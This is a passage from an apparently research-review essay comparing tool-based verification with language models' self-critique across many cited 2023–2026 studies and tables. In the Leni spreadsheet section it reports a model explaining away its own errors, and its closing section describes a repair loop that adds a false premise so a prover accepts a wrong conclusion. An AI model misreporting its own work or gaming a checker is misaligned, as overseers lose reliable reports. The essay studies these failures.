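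To measure what the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues removed them and kept the prompts the same. The model had to write the search evidence itself, or judge its program without seeing the output. The table shows the results for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The scores for factual questions measure how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer, and the maths scores are the percentage of correct answers.

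| Test | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA (factual, several steps) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Search added much more to the gains than the interpreter did. On the factual questions, the average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. On maths, it was 7.0 points with the interpreter and 5.5 without it, so ChatGPT achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain by relying on its own reading.

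The likely reason is that the interpreter only ran the program the model had already written. Running it shows whether the program crashes and what number it produces, but not whether it represents the problem correctly. A search, by contrast, can supply a fact the model didn't have.

An older model, text-davinci-003, depended more on the tools. Its average score on the factual questions did not improve without search. On GSM8k, it gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it, but on SVAMP it lost 3.3 points either way.

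Gou and colleagues also had the models rewrite offensive text, using a service called Perspective API to score its toxicity. The measured probability that ChatGPT would produce a toxic continuation fell from 0.192 to 0.040 with the tool and rose to 0.223 without it. This is the widest gap in the study but the least informative, because the same service supplied the feedback and scored the results.

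### GPT-4 as a critic of its own solutions

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems whose answers an ordinary program can check in full. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with disguised names, so that familiar words don't help.

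GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In the self-critique version, GPT-4 checked each proposed solution in a separate query. If it accepted the solution, that became the final answer. Otherwise, the system sent the criticism back with the full history of earlier attempts, and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In the other versions, a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as the critic. For graph colouring, this was a short program that compared the colours at the two ends of each connection.

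The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The vote and the "no feedback" column both use 15 separate answers to an unchanged prompt. The vote takes the most common answer, while in the "no feedback" column the checker accepts any correct one. In the last three columns, the prompt also includes GPT-4's earlier attempts and the checker's feedback on the last one, which is either only that it was wrong, its first error, or a list of all its errors.

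| Problem | One answer | Self-critique | Vote on 15 | Checker, no feedback | Checker, "wrong" | Checker, first error | Checker, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 28 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 42 | 68 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Self-critique left GPT-4 worse off than its first answer on three of the four problems. The sound checker helped on all of them, with or without feedback. The critic's error rates explain much of the difference:

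| Problem | Right solutions rejected (%) | Wrong solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Graph colouring | 95.8 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1 | 0.5 |

As the critic, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Only 16 of its own 100 first answers were right, so at that rate it would accept fewer than one of those 16 at the first check. After each rejection it tried again until the rounds ran out, and its later attempts were worse. The critic's overall accuracy of 72.4 per cent hides this problem because most of the colourings it judged were wrong. Rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4 per cent.

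Its written criticisms were also poor. They often referred to connections that weren't in the network and missed the real fault. In the Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6 per cent of them but accepted only 79.1 per cent, so it rejected some that it had just calculated correctly.

Blocksworld was the exception, with GPT-4 rejecting fewer correct plans and self-critique raising its score from 40 to 55 per cent. When the checker named the first error, the Blocksworld score rose from 60 to 87 per cent, while on the other three problems the scores at different levels of feedback were within 4 points of each other. When the checker gave no feedback and GPT-4 had 25 attempts instead of 15, the scores were 42 per cent on the Game of 24, 44 on graph colouring, 72 on Blocksworld and 14 on Mystery Blocksworld.

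The vote and the checker that gave no feedback used the same number of answers, so comparing them shows the value of the check itself. The model solved 40 per cent of the graph colouring problems with the checker and 14 per cent with the vote. But these problems are poorly suited to voting, because each has many correct solutions. Even if several of the fifteen answers were correct, they could all be different, and a wrong answer could get the most votes.

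The problems also suit tools unusually well. A colouring is right or wrong as a whole, and the program can read it without a language model translating it first. GPT-4 judged such solutions poorly, but we can't infer from this how well it could judge an explanation in ordinary prose, where no program could check every sentence.

### Self-correction without outside information

Huang, Chen and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using school maths, common-sense questions and questions that need several facts. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) summarise the finding in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*: language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and naive attempts can make their answers worse.

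The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, discussed in the first section, explains why earlier papers had reported better results. Some used the correct answers to choose which drafts the loop should revise. CRITIC tests this separately as an "oracle" setting. ChatGPT reached 83.9 per cent on GSM8k when the loop revised only the wrong programs, compared with 78.2 per cent when it had to find the errors itself.

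Other papers started from weak first drafts. Kamoi and colleagues argue that in a fair test, the model should be able to use the same tools for its first draft as for its revisions. Otherwise, the gain may come from having the tool, and using it earlier might have worked just as well. In the main CRITIC test, ChatGPT wrote its first answers to the factual questions without search, but Gou and colleagues also ran a version in which it could search from the start. Checking with search still improved its score on two of the three tests, from 64.8 to 72.2 on AmbigNQ and from 69.8 to 81.8 on TriviaQA, but not on HotpotQA, where it went from 50.2 to 50.0. The TriviaQA gain overstates the benefit of checking, because searching from the start had lowered the first-answer score by about 9 points.

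Kamoi and colleagues allow two exceptions to their negative conclusion about self-critique. A model can correct itself when its answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately, or when developers have trained it on many corrections.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly every new system for revising answers used an outside signal, such as a search, a solver or the result of running code. They also describe a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than it improved faithfulness to the original's meaning. If the same holds for explanations, a model that revises its own text may make a wrong explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

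### Newer models

Models have since become much better at checking solutions against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models SAT problems, in which the model has to make a logical formula, such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)", true by choosing which letters are true and which are false. As with graph colouring, a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. The models also answered multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

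Each model answered once, then reviewed its answer and gave a new one. In the table, "right answers lost", calculated from the published results, is the share of a model's correct first answers that it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | SAT, before and after (%) | Right answers lost, SAT (%) | Expert questions, before and after (%) | Right answers lost, expert questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
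| Mistral Large | 35 → 65 | 6 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 → 94 | 0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 → 93 | under 1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61 → 83 | under 1 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 97 → 100 | 0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.)

On SAT, self-critique fixed about half of Mistral Large's wrong answers and more than half of every other model's, and it made few of the right ones wrong. GPT-4, by contrast, rejected almost every correct colouring, although the tasks and prompts differ. Stav and colleagues did not test a sound checker, but a short program could have identified every wrong answer that remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 still had wrong answers on about 6 per cent of the problems, and Gemini had none. On problems like this, self-critique is therefore probably much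 closer to a sound checker than it used to be, but these are also problems that a program can check with certainty.

The models improved much less on the expert questions. All five scores rose, but four of the models changed more than half of their correct answers to wrong ones. These four still gained overall because they had started with far more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 23 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12 per cent of its wrong ones, so its review was closer to guessing again than to checking its first answers. Gemini went from wrong to right on about 11 per cent of all the questions and from right to wrong on about 9 per cent.

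Stav and colleagues found the same pattern in another benchmark, BBEH, which contains many kinds of reasoning problems. Two language models rated how easily a solver could verify an answer to each kind. Self-critique tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. Self-critique made almost no difference or lowered the score on problems such as recommending a film, which require little reasoning and offer little to verify.

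These tests compare two attempts with one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Models trained to reason at length may also have checked their work before giving the first answer, which may explain Gemini's small gains. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that asking such a model to revise its answer tests an additional round of revision and can't isolate the effect of its reasoning training. Liu and Meng's results, described in the first section, were similarly mixed. In their tests, o3-mini improved with self-critique, while GPT-5 got worse.

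Models can also be trained specifically to check solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions and better at judging those of other models. This fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for trained models.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for self-critique in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their system writes eight solutions to a maths problem, takes each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then chooses an answer by vote. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, it solved 58.0 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Voting on eight unrevised solutions solved 29.4 per cent, and using a separate scoring model to choose the best of eight solved 29.6 per cent.

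However, the system makes 104 model calls for each problem, while the plain vote makes eight. The criticism also accounted for less than half of the gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critic but kept the rewriting and correction, the small model still scored 55.6 per cent, so the criticism added 2.4 points. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math 7B, it added 1.2. The study did not include a version with a tool.

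### What a tool adds to a careful critic

Researchers who give a validator a tool usually also give it a better procedure, such as splitting the solution into steps and checking each one. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the two separately in *AgentV-RL*. Their validator checks a maths solution in two passes. One works forward from the problem and checks whether each step leads to the next. The other works back from the answer and checks whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. Each pass plans, checks the steps one at a time and gives a verdict, and it can run Python up to three times.

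In the main test, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 128 solutions to each problem and the validator picked the one it was most confident about. The table shows how often that solution was right on MATH500 and on problems from the 2023 Chinese college entrance exams.

| Validator | MATH500 (%) | Entrance exams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary reading | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Two-way check without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
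| Two-way check with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

The two-way check added 5.0 and 3.1 points before it used any tool, and Python added another 1.6 and 2.3. With only 32 solutions to choose from, the procedure alone gave no gain on the exam problems, and the whole 2.3-point gain came from adding Python. The first step of the comparison also tests more than the procedure, because Zhang and colleagues trained the validator on about 65,000 examples and it used more than three times as much text as the ordinary reading.

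The split makes sense if the two parts catch different errors. Python can catch a slip in a calculation, while reading backwards from the answer can reveal that the solution ignored a condition. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* proposes more generally that a remedy should work best when it targets the kind of error the model is making. Zhang and colleagues also found that in at least half of the cases where the validator reached a wrong verdict, it had run no code. A calculation might have prevented some of those mistakes, but others may have been errors that a calculation couldn't expose.

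A second experiment compares a tool with independent critics more directly. Qwen2.5 7B again wrote the solutions, but this time revised them using feedback from another model. On the exam problems, its first solutions scored about 37 per cent. After one revision, it reached 64.9 per cent with criticism from an ordinary Qwen3 4B, 67.0 with a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek R1, and 75.6 with the trained validator and Python. After three revisions, the scores were 69.6, 73.0 and 76.4.

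All of these critics helped, including those without a tool. This differs from the early results on self-critique, perhaps because the critics were often better at maths than the author and could give it their own solutions. The validator with Python was best, but its lead over the larger critic shrank from 8.6 points to 3.4. The experiment didn't test the validator without Python, so its lead may come more from the training than from the tool.

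### A company's account of its own system

The Leni study (Dastidar, July 2026) breaks down a larger gain in the same way. Leni sells an AI business analyst, so this is a vendor's evaluation of its own product. The system used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit workbooks in 400 spreadsheet tasks.

| Configuration | Tasks solved (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25 | – |
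| With Leni's prompts, surrounding software and self-checking | 89.75 | 9.5 |
| With the recalculation check added | 91.25 | 1.5 |

The library Claude uses to edit workbooks can write formulas but can't calculate them, so the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates every formula after each edit. A small language model then compares the results with the user's instructions, and if it finds a discrepancy, Claude revises the workbook. The check flagged eight workbooks, all of them wrong, and Claude repaired six. Most of these repairs involved values that weren't visible when Claude wrote the formula. The check missed another 32 wrong workbooks.

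The tool therefore added 1.5 points to a system that already checked its own work. The remaining 9.5 points are less certain, because the minimal prompt's score comes from a public leaderboard and Leni did not rerun that prompt under its own conditions.

Leni also changed which model read the recalculated values. When Claude, which had written the formulas, did the comparison instead of the small model, the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. The study attributes this to Claude explaining away its own mistakes. If so, even when a tool produces evidence of an error, the model that made it can still overlook it. A separate test used questions with invented premises and no outside tool. In that test, replacing the small model with the model that wrote the answers lowered the share of premises the system correctly rejected by 4 to 5 percentage points.

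A difference of four workbooks in single runs is very weak evidence. The small model also had special training for the comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the benefit of a fresh reader. Dastidar says the missing test is to have a strong model from another company read the same results.

### The missing comparison with debate

Most of these experiments compare a tool with a model that criticises its own output. None compares a tool with a debate among strong models from different developers, the kind of critique most likely to bring in different knowledge and errors. *Tool-MAD* (2026), which gives debating models search tools for checking facts, notes that tool-based systems have overwhelmingly used a single agent. This may partly explain why such comparisons are rare.

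*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) comes closest to testing tool checks and model critics side by side on explanations, although its experiments supply evidence as text instead of running a tool. Copies of one model debated whether factual and scientific claims were true. Shin then split their responses into separate statements and measured how well the supplied evidence supported them. In one form of debate, the models kept 88 per cent of the accuracy they had without debating, but the support score fell by 43 per cent. In another, which ended in a majority vote and so returned an answer without reasons, the support score fell to 1.7 per cent of its original level, which Shin describes as the elimination of reasoning.

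Shin's explanation is that each round of debate works like a copy of a copy. Let *E* be the evidence, *O*ₜ the text after round *t*, and *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ) the amount of information that the text carries about the evidence. If each round depends only on the text from the round before, then on average

*I*(*E*; *O*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ).

The debaters can lose details of the evidence but can't recover them. The result doesn't apply if they can reread the evidence in every round. It also concerns only information about the evidence, and a critic can improve an explanation without adding such information. For example, a critic that points out that the coat's reduction applies to the raised price corrects the author's reasoning without adding any facts about the coat.

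When Shin replaced argument with questions about the evidence and supplied that evidence again in each round, the support score returned to 98 per cent of its level without debate. The outside evidence therefore restored the support lost through debate but did not make explanations better supported than those from a model working alone. The score is also hard to validate. Shin asked people to rate how faithful the responses were to the evidence, and their agreement with one another was close to chance.

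## Whether the gain comes from the tool's verdict or its feedback

Suppose a proof assistant rejects a model's proof, the model tries again with the error message in its prompt, and the second proof passes. The message may have shown the model what to change. But the model might also have succeeded by starting over without the message, in which case the proof assistant helped only by rejecting the bad proof and accepting the good one.

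If the verdict alone produces the gain, a validator only has to filter new attempts. If the gain depends on the feedback, the validator also has to diagnose each fault well enough for a model to fix it, which makes it much harder to build.

### What filtering alone can do

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

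1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.2, four attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so 59 per cent of sets of four contain at least one success. With ten attempts, 89 per cent do. These gains require a sound checker to identify a successful attempt, because an attempt picked at random would still be right only 20 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the model makes one attempt and then up to three repairs, each of which works only 10 per cent of the time. The loop succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9³, or 42 per cent. Three fresh attempts would have done better than the three repairs, even though the repairs doubled the success rate from 20 per cent. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) show in *Compile to Compress* that, in general and under simplifying assumptions, repair is worth more than a fresh attempt only if the model is more likely to fix the failed draft than to solve the problem from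 scratch.

Filtering has limits too. Extra attempts won't help a model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others, though it also averages 20 per cent. Filtering is also less reliable when the checker is unsound. If the checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and *p* is 0.2, the first answer it accepts is right 71 per cent of the time. On harder problems, with *p* at 0.02, that falls to 17 per cent.

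### Lean proofs with and without the error message

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the parts of a repair prompt. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with thinking mode turned off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in Lean proofs. From MiniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems stated in Lean, they kept only hard problems, which Qwen had solved in an average of 2.35 per cent of screening attempts.

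For each problem, they took one failed proof by the same model and the error Lean reported for it. They then varied what the model saw and sampled four new proofs in each condition. A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one. In two controls, they replaced the real error with one from another problem, chosen either at random or to match the real error's general type and length. In a third, they replaced the failed proof with one for a different theorem.

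| Shown with the problem | Qwen, solved of 167 | DeepSeek, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to produce a complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Both, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, with the failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| Both, with the failed proof and a random wrong error | 26 | 16 |
| Both, with the failed proof and a matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
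| Both, with the correct error only | 41 | 30 |
| Both, with a random wrong error only | 39 | 32 |
| Both, with a matched wrong error only | 47 | 32 |
| Both, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Neither model clearly did better with any kind of feedback than with the plain instruction. Qwen's drop from 45 to 40 is not good evidence that it did worse, because about the same share of its individual proofs passed in both conditions. The passes were spread over fewer problems. DeepSeek's drop from 34 to 12 is much larger.

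Most of the harm came from showing Qwen the failed proof. With that proof in the prompt, adding the correct error message raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40, while wrong error messages raised it only to 26 or 27. Qwen was therefore using the message's information about that particular proof. When the proof was hidden, the correct error message was no better than one from another problem. The feedback seems only to have repaired the harm caused by the failed proof.

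Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used syntax from Lean 3, which the newer Lean 4 rejects. The correct error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on these problems and from 10 to 15 on the other 117. The recovery also depended on the wording of the prompt. Without the instruction to produce a complete proof, adding the error message to the failed proof raised Qwen's total only from 23 to 28.

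Li and Li also ran longer tests with up to 64 attempts, on 11 problems per model. For Qwen, fresh attempts eventually succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent when each prompt included recent failed proofs and their errors, and 22.7 per cent when it included only the proofs. With so few problems, the gap between 62.8 and 44.5 per cent could be due to chance. For DeepSeek, fresh attempts reached 75.3 per cent, and both kinds of history reached 24.5 per cent. DeepSeek's highest score, 82 per cent, came when the prompts included errors from other problems and no proofs, and the content of those errors can hardly explain the result. Repair also had no advantage when both methods got the same number of tokens instead of the same number of attempts.

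### Copying the failed attempt

Copying probably caused the damage. When the prompt included the model's own failed proof, Qwen reproduced that proof exactly in 16.6 per cent of its new attempts, and DeepSeek did so in 60.8 per cent. These attempts were wasted because Lean had already rejected the proofs. When the prompt instead included a failed proof of another theorem, the models reproduced their own earlier proof in only 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of attempts, and solved about as many problems as they did with no proof in the prompt. A longer prompt containing bad Lean code therefore doesn't by itself explain the damage.

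The arithmetic of filtering gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in solved problems copying could explain. If 60.8 per cent of attempts are copies and the rest succeed at the usual rate of 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success in four attempts falls from 59 to 28 per cent. DeepSeek's drop from 35 solved problems to 14 is proportionally similar. At Qwen's copying rate the chance falls only to 52 per cent, but Qwen lost almost half its solved problems. Exact copying therefore can't fully explain Qwen's loss, although a model may also stay close to a bad approach without repeating it word for word.

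Li and Li do not claim that copying causes the loss. On the 117 problems without Lean 3 syntax, Qwen copied almost as often as on the others, but seeing the failed proof reduced the number it solved by only 2. It had solved just 12 of them to begin with, so the number could not have fallen much.

Li and Li list other limits. Each problem had only one failed proof, and a different one might have been more useful. They deliberately chose hard problems, and the statements of 30 of them no longer work with Lean's current library, so every condition failed on those. DeepSeek may also have been unable to act on its errors. In its failed one-step attempts, 93 per cent of the names that Lean didn't recognise had been valid in an older version of the library, and the model may not have known the new ones. They also cite work by Requena and colleagues (2026), in which frontier models with a library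 search tool did better by refining a proof than by repeatedly starting over, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

### Placebo feedback for programs

Three studies in 2026 tested feedback on code against placebos, which are messages that look like feedback but contain nothing about the fault. If real feedback helps only because it prompts another attempt, the placebo should help just as much.

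*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) covers 290 cases in which one of three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, had failed a programming task eight times. Each condition allowed four more attempts. Fresh attempts solved 26 tasks. When the model was shown its failed code, it solved only 8, and adding generic advice as a placebo raised this to 11. Replacing the advice with up to six tests that the code had failed raised it to 26. Showing the failed tests without the code solved 15. The content of the feedback clearly mattered, but the best result only matched fresh attempts, as with Qwen in Lean.

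In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found no such effect from the feedback's content. Verma gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 378 programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failed first answer. The placebo told the model only that its program was wrong, while the real feedback gave the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In a fourth condition, the model also had to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

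| Model size | First answer (%) | Fresh retries (%) | Failed code and notice (%) | Failed code and test output (%) | Test output and explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The differences between the notice and the test output are too small to be significant. In the first row, the score with test output is 12.2 points higher than the first answer's but 6.1 points lower than the score with fresh retries, so comparing it only with the first answer makes it easy to mistake the effect of retrying for the effect of feedback.

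The models in this study copied too. They produced a nearly identical program in 33 to 68 per cent of retries when they could see their failed code, and in 2 to 14 per cent when they couldn't. Seeing the failed code did less damage to models with better first answers. A weak version of DeepSeek-Coder, which got 20.1 per cent of its first answers right, lost 13.8 points when shown its failed code with a notice, while the largest Qwen lost 1.9. Stronger models may be harmed less by seeing their own drafts, but Verma judged the trend from only six configurations.

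In the third study, *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) used 40 tasks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model found especially hard. The model solved 10 when prompted with real error patterns and 12 when prompted with a placebo. İşcan also trained small add-ons to the model. The model solved 8 tasks after training on real errors, 10 after training on errors assigned to the wrong tasks, and 8 with no extra training. With so few tasks, these differences are weak evidence that real errors help or hurt.

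The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. İşcan's first study used only tasks on which eight attempts had already failed, while Verma's retried every task whose first answer had failed. But the content effect in İşcan's first study may also be fragile, since it changed direction in a separate sample of 60 cases. In both that study and Verma's, repairing an answer with real feedback never clearly beat starting again. Similarly, in Stechly and colleagues' earlier tests with GPT-4, a sound checker did about as well without feedback as with it on every problem except Blocksworld.

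### Models trained to repair

Most of these experiments gave feedback to models that had not been specially trained to use it. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained models to do so. They damaged 39,492 correct proofs in various ways, such as swapping one proof command for a similar one, to produce about 260,000 broken proofs with Lean's error messages. After training on these, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired 27.4 per cent of proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1 per cent.

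This shows that models can learn to repair proofs, but a damaged proof is easier to repair than a real failure because a similar correct proof is known to exist. The trained Qwen fixed 39.7 per cent of proofs with swapped commands, but only 13.2 per cent of those where a model had rewritten several lines. The main comparison is with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether repair is better than a fresh attempt.

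Li, Tian and Wang made that comparison. They trained one copy of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on a mixture of repairs and direct solutions and another on direct solutions alone. Every version had 64 attempts per problem. The copy trained on the mixture chose at random between writing a new proof and repairing an earlier one. For a repair, it was given only the earlier proof and its errors.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on direct solutions | Trained to repair as well |
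|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (%) | 84.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| ProofNet (%) | 15.6 | 19.1 | 23.7 |
| MathOlympiadBench (%) | 14.7 | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| PutnamBench (problems of 660) | 32 | 28 | 63 |

This is the strongest evidence here that a repair loop can beat fresh attempts. The gain disappears on MiniF2F, where direct attempts already solve most problems, but the results by difficulty show why mixing the two is useful. On 26 problems of medium difficulty, the repair-trained model solved 20 with fresh attempts and 16 with repeated repair. On the 38 hardest, fresh attempts solved 4, repeated repair 5 and the random mixture 7. A version that learned which draft to work on next solved 10. The same training helped the smaller Kimina-Prover 8B less, raising its PutnamBench total from 10 to 17 problems.

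A system can also repair individual steps during the proof search. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a small model propose up to eight next steps at each point in a proof. When Lean rejected a step, a larger model trained by Wang and colleagues tried to correct it using the error. One repair per step raised the share of 1,990 theorems proved from 34.8 to 38.7 per cent. When both versions had 600 seconds per theorem, the version with repair was 2.8 percentage points ahead, but it could fall behind when the limit was about 50 seconds.

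The repairs that worked were mostly simple. The repair model fixed 14.6 per cent of steps that had made no progress but only 1.8 per cent of type mismatches, which often call for a different approach. But the experiment doesn't show that the error messages caused the gain. The gain could also have come from adding a second, larger model, and no run gave that model blank or wrong error messages.

In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) varied how much detail an error message gave. They planted one type error in each of 60 short programs and asked a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B to fix them. The agent succeeded in 33.5 per cent of trials when it saw only test failures, 41.7 per cent when the message named the conflicting types, 47.8 per cent when the message also showed where the conflict appeared, and 52.8 per cent when it listed all the code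 involved. Successful fixes usually came on the first edit, so the fuller messages were probably helping the agent find the fault, not just giving it more chances. Claude Haiku 4.5 had less room to improve, and rose from 92.8 to 95.7 per cent.

These programs were correct apart from one mistake, and so were many of the broken proofs that Wang and colleagues used. Feedback that locates the mistake lets the model keep the rest of the draft instead of having to get it right again. The failed proofs in Li and Li's tests may instead have been wrong from the start. Feedback can also supply information that a fresh attempt would lack. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found that o3-mini's accuracy improved by 15 per cent when it received feedback from a program explaining why its answer was in an unreadable format.

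### Explanations refined over ten rounds

The same doubt applies to explanations. Explanation-Refiner's pass rate on everyday scenes rose from 36 to 84 per cent over ten rounds, but this doesn't show that Isabelle's feedback caused the rise. If every explanation had an independent 36 per cent chance of passing each of eleven checks, 99 per cent would pass at least once without any feedback. The pass rate on the QASC science questions rose from 12 to 55 per cent, where the same calculation gives 75 per cent.

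These are upper limits, since real explanations differ in difficulty and the hard ones would keep failing. On WorldTree, the pass rate rose from 2 to 37 per cent, above the limit of 20 per cent, which suggests that the feedback contributed. But 2 per cent is only a handful of explanations, so the true starting rate, and therefore the limit, could well be higher. Many first failures came from syntax errors in the translation, so translating the same explanation again might have fixed some of them.

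The main published comparisons don't show whether the gain comes from the tool's verdict or its feedback. The ones for Explanation-Refiner and *VeriCoT* are between results before and after revision, or between one repair loop and another. In the tests of *LogicTrack*, ordinary reasoning got no extra attempts, and the two systems compared with LORIS also used feedback.

A better test would give every method the same number of checks. The first method would write a new explanation each time. The other three would revise the old one, the second knowing only that it had failed, the third using an error from a different explanation, and the fourth using the real error. If revising with the real error worked better than revising with the unrelated one, the content of the feedback would matter. A validator that diagnoses faults would be worth building only if revising with the real error also worked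 better than writing a new explanation each time.

Feedback may help more with long explanations than it did in these experiments. Suppose an explanation has 50 steps, each with an independent 0.95 chance of being right. A complete attempt has an 8 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is 27 per cent. If a sound checker can test each step separately, and the model gets up to four attempts at each one, the whole explanation will almost certainly be right. The checker can achieve this without describing the fault, as long as it identifies the step that failed so that the model can keep the rest.

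Fresh attempts also don't help someone who wants to correct an existing text. People wrote the explanations that Explanation-Refiner started with, and a newly sampled explanation would have replaced their work without showing them what was wrong with it.

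## How much of an explanation a tool can check

A model critic reads the explanation itself, whereas a tool checks a representation of it, such as a set of formulas, a script or a simulated scene. The result applies to the explanation only if the representation matches it. Sceptics consider this dependence the most serious weakness of tools, because even a tool that never makes a mistake has it.

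An explanation can pass a tool's check and still fail its reader in four ways.

The translation may not mean the same thing as the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because Lean will reject any attempted proof. A mistake that turned a hard theorem into an easy one would be more dangerous because Lean would accept the proof. Simulations can have the same problem. In the ramp example, the verdict depended on whether the validator included air.

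A prover can confirm a false conclusion if the premises are false. For example, if it receives "whales live in the sea" and "everything that lives in the sea is a fish", it will confirm that whales are fish.

The part of an explanation that matters may be impossible to encode. Suppose a doctor recommends tablets because they work almost as well as injections and the patient dreads needles. A program can compare the trial results, but any number a model assigned to the dread would be made up. The solver language in *VeriCoT* covers general rules and simple arithmetic. If the model can't express a step in it after three attempts to add the missing vocabulary, the system marks the step as untranslatable. The system's pass rates don't separate these cases from real errors in reasoning, so they don't show how much of the text couldn't be encoded.

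Finally, a correct explanation may be irrelevant or useless. If an engineer asks why a bridge collapsed, the answer "its supports could no longer carry the load" may be true, and the collapse follows from it, but the engineer needs to know why the supports had weakened. PEIRCE's soft critics would probably miss this omission too, because the answer is short and contains no hedging.

### A false premise that completes the proof

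A repair loop can turn a correct rejection into a wrong acceptance. Suppose a model writes, "Whales live in the sea, so they are fish." A prover rejects this because nothing connects living in the sea with being a fish. The model receives that feedback and supplies the connection:

1. Whales live in the sea.
2. Everything that lives in the sea is a fish. (Added in the repair.)
3. Therefore, whales are fish.

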